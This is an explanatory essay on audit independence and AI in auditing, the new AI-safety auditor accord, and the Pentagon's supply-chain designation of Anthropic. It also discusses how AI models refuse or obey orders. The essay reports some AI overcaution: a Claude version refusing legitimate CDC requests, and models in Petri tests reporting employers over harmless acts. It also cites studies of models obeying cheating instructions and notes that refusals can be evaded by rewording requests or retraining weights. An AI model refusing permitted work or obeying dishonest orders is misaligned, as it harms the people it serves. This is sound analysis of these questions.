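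If Coffee is right, Sarbanes-Oxley weakened the pressure on auditors without removing it. It took away most consulting fees and put a committee between managers and the auditor. But a partner can still lose a large client by saying no, and only four firms are now big enough to audit most of the largest companies. Governments have been wary of prosecuting any of the four since Andersen collapsed, so the threat of the most severe punishment is less credible.

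### Fewer deficiencies, and fewer penalties

PCAOB inspectors examine a selection of audits each year and record a serious deficiency when the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion. They found such deficiencies in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024, across firms of all sizes.

The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) did much better. Their combined rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to Flook. In 2025, the rate was 5% at both Deloitte and EY, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG. BDO, which took over from EY at Super Micro, had a rate of 34%, though this doesn't show anything about the Super Micro audit.

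A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong, as PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte. The auditor may have checked too little and still reached the right answer, just as a doctor who pre-signed an abortion form may have approved a lawful abortion. The samples are also small. Inspectors found problems in three of the 64 Deloitte audits they reviewed, so three more would have doubled the rate.

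*PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, describes the lower rates as meaningful progress. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, expresses scepticism because continuing the earlier trend would have produced a rate of about 17%, twice the reported figure. The PCAOB published a study explaining the previous year's improvement but nothing similar this time.

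The inspectors may have changed more than the auditors. Ellis (2026) reports in *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms* that the Trump administration has pressed the PCAOB to regulate less, and that over the past year the board's leadership has been replaced and its budget cut. Penalties also dropped in 2025. Cornerstone Research counted 28 completed disciplinary actions over audits before the board's chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year. Neither set of figures can show whether audits improved or inspectors became more lenient, and both may have happened.

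### Testing every transaction

Auditors have traditionally checked a sample of a company's transactions because checking them all was impractical. Software can check them all, but it won't necessarily find the most serious problems.

Suppose a company issued 100,000 sales invoices last year. Fifty are for goods that never left the warehouse, and have no delivery note. Another 20 are for invented sales, which a manager has backed with forged orders and delivery notes. The company has also left a large loan out of its books. One auditor picks 60 invoices at random. A second auditor uses a program to match every invoice to an order and a delivery note, and the program wrongly flags 1% of the honest invoices.

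| Problem | Random sample of 60 | Program checking all 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 invoices with no delivery note | 3% chance of picking at least one | Flags all 50, along with about 1,000 honest invoices |
| 20 invoices with forged documents | 1.2% chance of picking at least one, which then looks genuine unless the auditor contacts the customer | Passes nearly all of them |
| Missing loan | Not found | Not found |

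The program is far better at catching missing paperwork. But about 95% of its warnings are false, and clearing them at 15 minutes each takes more than 260 hours of work. A team short of time could dismiss warnings in batches, the way Cigna's doctors refused claims, or make the program less sensitive.

In practice, auditors do better than the sample in this example because they deliberately choose large or unusual transactions. They also look for evidence outside the company, by writing to customers and asking banks what the company owes. AI could do much of this too, such as searching public registers for a supposed customer or comparing a contract with the emails used to negotiate it. The important difference is whether the auditor, human or AI, looks beyond the records that managers supply.

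The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for years and reportedly relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee without asking the bank that was supposed to hold much of the money. A program that checked every transaction against those documents would have found no discrepancies.

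Software would have helped even less at Enron, because Andersen already knew about many of the partnerships. Bass had warned the firm, and it reassigned him. If a program had flagged the same transactions, an Andersen partner would still have had to be willing to act on the warning.

### What firms automate and what regulators ask

All of the Big Four now use software to analyse complete sets of records. In 2017 PwC introduced a program that searches a company's main ledger for unusual entries. KPMG uses software from the Canadian company MindBridge to score transactions by risk. Deloitte has long used AI to read contracts and leases. In 2025 KPMG began adding AI agents to its audit platform for tasks such as matching expenses to invoices and searching for unrecorded debts.

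These investments seem to have helped. In 2022 Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues used the CVs of more than 310,000 employees to estimate how much 36 large audit firms had invested in AI. Firms that invested one standard deviation more had clients who were 5% less likely to have to correct their accounts later. The study predates generative AI, and better-run firms may have both invested more in AI and done better audits, although the researchers tried to rule this out.

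In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, reviewed how the six largest firms approve new automated tools. It found that the firms tracked how much staff used the tools but did not formally measure whether the tools improved audits. Guidance published at the same time explains how to document the use of AI, with a worked example of a program that looks for suspicious accounting entries. A regulator that wants firms to explain a tool should also want to know whether it works, which the six firms' records could not show.

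American rules changed too in 2024, when the PCAOB amended its standards to cover technology-assisted analysis and the SEC approved the amendments that August. If a program picks out transactions for a closer look, the auditor must determine whether they point to misstatements or weak controls. The auditor must also assess whether electronic records the company received from outsiders, such as bank data, are reliable. The amendments apply to financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025, so most companies will first be affected in their 2026 accounts. The amendments address the kind of problem Wirecard had more directly than any requirement to test more transactions would.

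### Who signs, and who learns to doubt

An American audit firm signs the opinion in its own name and, since 2017, has had to disclose the partner responsible. In Britain the partner signs personally. Auditing standards make this partner responsible for the audit whatever software the team used, so for now a regulator can still punish an individual when auditors use AI.

Testing every invoice could make that person easier to punish. An auditor who checks 60 of 100,000 invoices has an honest excuse for missing a fraud in the rest. If a program flagged the fraud and an audit assistant dismissed the warning, investors' lawyers can find the warning in the file. Partners therefore have a reason to take warnings seriously, but also to prefer software that produces fewer of them.

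As juniors, partners learned to notice when something looked odd by comparing invoices with delivery notes. AI is taking over that work. Fedyk and colleagues found that firms investing more in AI later employed fewer auditors, mainly at junior levels. In 2025 a senior partner at PwC said that within three years new recruits would do managers' work, supervising AI that handled routine tasks.

Those recruits might learn more from questioning odd transactions than from photocopying ordinary ones. But skills can disappear without anyone noticing. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) studied a Finnish company that had relied for years on software to account for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. When the company dropped the software, it discovered that its accountants no longer understood the task well enough to do it. Nobody has yet followed a generation of auditors trained with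 AI to see how often they challenge a client.

The experiments on doctors suggested that professionals accept wrong advice from software too readily. An experiment published by Benjamin Commerford and colleagues in 2022 found the opposite problem in auditors, who proposed smaller corrections to managers' estimates when the contrary evidence came from their firm's AI than when it came from a human specialist. Clients would welcome this distrust, because it gives auditors an excuse to accept the managers' figure.

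Audit firms that use the same AI program could also miss the same fraud. When Super Micro changed auditors, investors got a second opinion from people who had formed their own view of the company. If both firms had used the same program, any agreement between them would have been weaker evidence than it seemed. Managers might also get hold of the program and adjust a false entry until it passed. Audit firms already share standards and training, so their mistakes have never been fully independent. The Big Four have mostly built their own platforms, but smaller firms are more likely to buy the same products, and the underlying AI models may come from the same few companies.

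### Auditors for AI companies

Governments have begun asking auditors to check AI itself. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

After meeting with the companies on 3 December, the White House set a deadline of 31 December for each company to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January to adopt minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls, so the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to audit against.

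Financial auditors can check accounts against detailed accounting rules, but AI auditors have no equally settled rules for how safe a model must be. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own safety policy, but this would give the public little assurance if the policy were weak.

Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She worries that an evaluator might review safety controls it had helped design, or accept an assignment so narrow that a favourable report would mean little. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and independent checks on evaluators' work. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from such rules, but Sarbanes-Oxley banned similar conflicts for good reason.

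No state licenses people specifically to audit AI safety. An accountant who did this work could still lose an accounting licence for misconduct, but a computer scientist might not have a licence. The PCAOB does not inspect these audits. Investors who rely on a careless financial audit can sometimes sue the auditor, but it is unclear whether someone harmed by an AI model could sue the firm that assessed it.

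Coffee's problem could also be worse here. Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, but a small firm that specialises in testing AI could depend on one developer for much of its income. Accounting firms are less dependent on any one client but have less experience of how models behave. Desai recommends combining both kinds of expertise, which would help with competence, but the developer would still pay for the audit.

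The resignation of an AI company's safety auditor would also have less effect than EY's did. The SEC's rule requiring companies to announce an auditor's departure covers only financial auditors. Super Micro needed a new auditor's opinion to stay listed on the stock market, but an AI company doesn't need a safety auditor's opinion to release a model. Congress could change that by requiring a qualified auditor's approval before release and making resignations public, but it would first have to decide who counts as qualified.

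## The Pentagon and Anthropic: refusal by AI models and their developers

When software replaces professionals, the state depends less on people who might refuse, but the company that makes the software can still refuse to supply it for certain uses, or train it to refuse. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has tried both. It refused to let the American military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and in March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security.

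### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let military users do some things that it forbade its commercial customers to do, such as offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But its terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which broadly means using weapons that attack without a person deciding on each target.

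Anthropic could not technically enforce either limit, so the limits would work only if the Pentagon kept its word. Once Claude was running on the Pentagon's systems, the company could not read users' prompts, alter the model or switch it off.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would not protect people. He offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

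In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's capabilities. But he said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department, and gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that someone might use to sabotage or spy on government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, on the ground that the country could not do without it.

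Amodei replied on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next morning his negotiator, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

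### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic had to sue in two courts, because Congress sends challenges under one of the laws straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. An early ruling in San Francisco led the administration to remove the labels covered by that ruling, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But in April the Washington court declined to suspend the other label while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records.

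On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to models the military was already using. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin found this hard to believe because officials were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, at the same time.

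A week later Michael said that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The designation under the second law was still in effect because Lin had no power to review it.

The Washington court upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, reports that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao read the second law, passed in 2018, as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its use. They held that a supplier's good intentions are irrelevant because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They accepted that Anthropic has no remote switch, but pointed out that the company shapes Claude's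 behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use old versions for ever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that they also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" meant deliberate subversion by deceit, because it appears in the statute beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She did not think Congress meant it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. The trade association CCIA, which had filed a brief on Anthropic's side, makes a similar argument about technology contractors generally in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic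 Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

The two courts agree more than the results suggest. The law Lin interpreted covers only sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the Washington majority had "no quarrel" with her reading. But they disagree about why the Pentagon acted. The majority said it was because Anthropic refused a contract term, and Lin said it was because Anthropic criticised the government. Michael's memo supports both explanations, because in it he complains about the company's terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon would probably not have designated Anthropic if the company had signed, but a supplier that had refused quietly might have lost only the contract.

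On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not appear to have decided by early December, so the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

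### Whether a company should have a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. People who dislike Hegseth's methods can still take the objection seriously. Voters elect a president and Congress to decide how the country fights, and they cannot remove Amodei. Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses".

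Michael gave two examples of that uncertainty. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. The Pentagon would have needed to call only to get around a ban that it could otherwise have respected or refused to agree to, though no commander wants to telephone a software company during an attack. In the second example, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, reportedly the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

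Like defenders of doctors who refuse to take part in executions, Anthropic can answer that it left the government free to go elsewhere. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Hegseth said he had many. This answer would be weaker if the Pentagon had no good substitute. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which suggests switching was not easy. If every leading developer insisted on the same two limits, a handful of companies would in effect set national policy on autonomous weapons.

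Competition between developers prevents that, but it also limits what one company's refusal can achieve. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's refusal stopped a weapon or a surveillance programme, though it did force the government to argue openly for unrestricted use. Anthropic says that the designation has lost it billions of dollars in business. California, by contrast, did not tell hospitals to stop employing the two anesthesiologists who withdrew from Michael Morales's execution.

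### Which orders models will follow

A developer can also build refusal into the model, which would decline a request wherever it was running. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested how readily models cheat when told to. They ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, mostly using a game in which people report a die roll and earn more for higher numbers.

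About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When others had a machine report for them and could set its goal anywhere between accuracy and profit, only 12–16% chose full honesty. Setting a goal let participants get the extra money without lying themselves or telling the machine exactly how to lie.

The researchers then had people write instructions in ordinary language and gave them to other people or to AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the instructions called for outright cheating, the human helpers obeyed roughly 25–40% of the time. The models obeyed between about 60% and more than 90% of the time, depending on the model and whether the task was tax evasion or something else. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) also notes this gap. Explicitly forbidding the particular kind of cheating made models refuse more often,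 and worked better than a general reminder to be ethical.

The stakes were small, and the human helpers were not professionals with careers to protect. The models are also long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. A later test suggests that developers also have to worry about models objecting too much. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to test others in invented situations, and tried it on 14 models. Some tried to report their employer even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. They seemed to react to the outline of a story about corporate crime without checking whether anyone would be hurt.

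The government's lawyers raised a real example of a model refusing too much. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that anyone had intended it. A model's refusal may therefore be a mistake, and people who need the work may have no quick way to challenge it.

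### What Anthropic tells Claude to refuse

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which it uses in training to explain how the model should behave and why. Anthropic observes that illegitimate attempts to seize power have historically needed "many human hands", including soldiers, officials and ordinary employees, who could refuse to help. If AI does their work, that check might disappear. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

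To judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the people involved are using fair methods or relying on fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. In the most extreme cases Claude must refuse regardless of the arguments. In other cases it has to use judgement, which is closer to moral filtering than anything in the software that renews prescriptions in Utah.

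The passage might not have settled the Pentagon dispute, because an elected government that uses AI for surveillance under existing law is not obviously seizing power. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some specialised models do not fully fit it. The Pentagon used dedicated models called Claude Gov, so outsiders cannot assume that these would refuse the same requests as the general-access models.

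Anthropic also keeps the power to retrain Claude and so change what it refuses to do. Under the constitution, Claude may act as a conscientious objector and decline to help, but it must not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to avoid retraining. This rule makes sense because a model with mistaken values that resisted correction could be very dangerous. But it also means Claude's refusals last only as long as Anthropic wants to keep them and nobody forces Anthropic to remove them.

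### AI that follows the law

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed a different standard in *Law-Following AI*, published in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2025. They argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, particularly government, should refuse to break important laws, such as the criminal law and the constitution, even when the person they work for orders them to. Otherwise an official could use AI "henchmen" that obey any order and have no fear of prison.

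O'Keefe and colleagues build on the law that governs people who act for others. An employee who commits a crime on an employer's orders is still guilty, which gives the employee a reason to refuse. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an analysis of their proposal, explains that the employee's own duty to obey the law stops employers from profiting from harm their agents do. Software cannot feel the threat of punishment, so O'Keefe and colleagues want designers to build in the obedience to law that punishment encourages in people.

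This would answer much of the objection about vetoes, because legislators would decide what the model refuses. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, so in principle it would lose nothing if the model refused unlawful ones. In practice, it would have to accept the model's refusals, sometimes of orders that its own lawyers considered legal. If the model always deferred to those lawyers, it would refuse only orders they already considered illegal.

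Law-following AI would also not have addressed Amodei's worry about surveillance, because he thought the law itself was out of date. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) explains more generally that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them at great speed or scale, and that legislators have often not considered the difference. Many crimes also depend on the offender's intent, a test that is hard to apply to software. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to care about checks and balances even where the law does not require them. But unelected people at a company wrote that standard, so Hegseth could make the same complaint about it that he made about the contract.

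### Fifty people or fifty copies

Suppose officials can ask 50 people to help with something wrong, and each person decides independently. How much the refusals matter depends on whether the officials need one helper or all 50. If they need only one and each person has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all 50 refuse is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.5%, so the officials will almost certainly find someone. If they need all 50 and each person has a 90% chance of agreeing, their chance of success is also about 0.5%. Fifty copies of one model that always answer alike amount to a single decision, so these calculations don't apply to them.

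| What the officials need | Chance that each one refuses | Success with 50 independent people | Success with 50 identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One helper | 90% | 99.5% | 10% |
| All 50 | 10% | 0.5% | 90% |

When a task needs only one helper, a refusal is therefore harder to get around if every available helper is a copy of the same AI model. Missouri needed only one willing anesthesiologist, and the Justice Department needed only one lawyer to sign the motion in the Adams case. If every doctor or lawyer had been a copy of one reluctant model, neither could have found a willing one by asking others. A coup or a large programme of illegal surveillance usually needs many people, any of whom might refuse. Copies remove that protection, because once one of them agrees, all of them do.

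People talk to colleagues, follow leaders and share a professional culture, so they tend to refuse or accept in groups. Suppose there is an even chance that all 50 people make the same decision and an even chance that each decides independently. The officials then succeed about 55% of the time if they need one helper and 45% of the time if they need all 50, so most of the difference between the two tasks disappears.

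Officials can also replace people who refuse. If a tenth of people say no, a planner who needs 50 helpers has to ask about 56. The five or six who refuse then know about the plan, and any of them could warn a judge or a journalist. If the plan is secret, that risk is probably a greater danger to it than the loss of their labour.

Copies of a model can also respond differently when a user rewords a request, hides its purpose or splits it into innocent-looking parts. If each new attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts would give the officials a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Officials can make those attempts without witnesses, and they can also try other companies' models. If five models decide independently and each has a 90% chance of refusing, there is a 41% chance that at least one agrees.

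The figures also depend on a fixed chance of refusal, but a developer can change that chance through training. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can often train the refusals away at little cost. An afternoon's work may be enough to stop a model that refuses 90% of the time from refusing at all.

### What refusing costs, and who finds out

A doctor who refuses may lose a job or a career. This discourages refusal, but it also gives others reason to take a refusal seriously, because people seldom give up that much over a trivial objection. People took Danielle Sassoon's resignation in the Adams case seriously for this reason. A model gives up nothing when it declines a request, so outsiders can learn little from the refusal alone about how serious the request was.

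A doctor who refuses a request can explain her reasons in public and be questioned in court, but a model can often explain its reasons only to the person it refused. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored users' requests for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. If Claude Gov had refused an illegal order, the Pentagon would have known, but Anthropic might never have found out. A developer or a law could require such refusals to be reported to an inspector or a congressional committee, though the military would have good reasons to keep some of them secret.

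A government facing reluctant doctors must persuade or replace them one at a time, and those it dismisses can still tell others what happened. It can replace a model that refuses with a competitor's by signing one contract. If it instead compels the developer to retrain the model, every copy changes at once, and the old version can't tell anyone.

The developer is more like a doctor than the model is. Anthropic could explain its refusal publicly, lose money over it and take the government to court. Former officials, former judges and employees of rival companies filed briefs supporting it. But a developer has no professional licence, and no duty to a profession that would still bind it after a change of management. Investors or a new chief executive could drop both limits next year. The law also gives the developer little protection if it keeps them. If Henderson's reading of the 2018 law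 prevails, a supplier that states its limits openly could lose a contract over them but could not be labelled a security threat for doing so. An outside doctor who declines to help with an execution is in roughly the same position.
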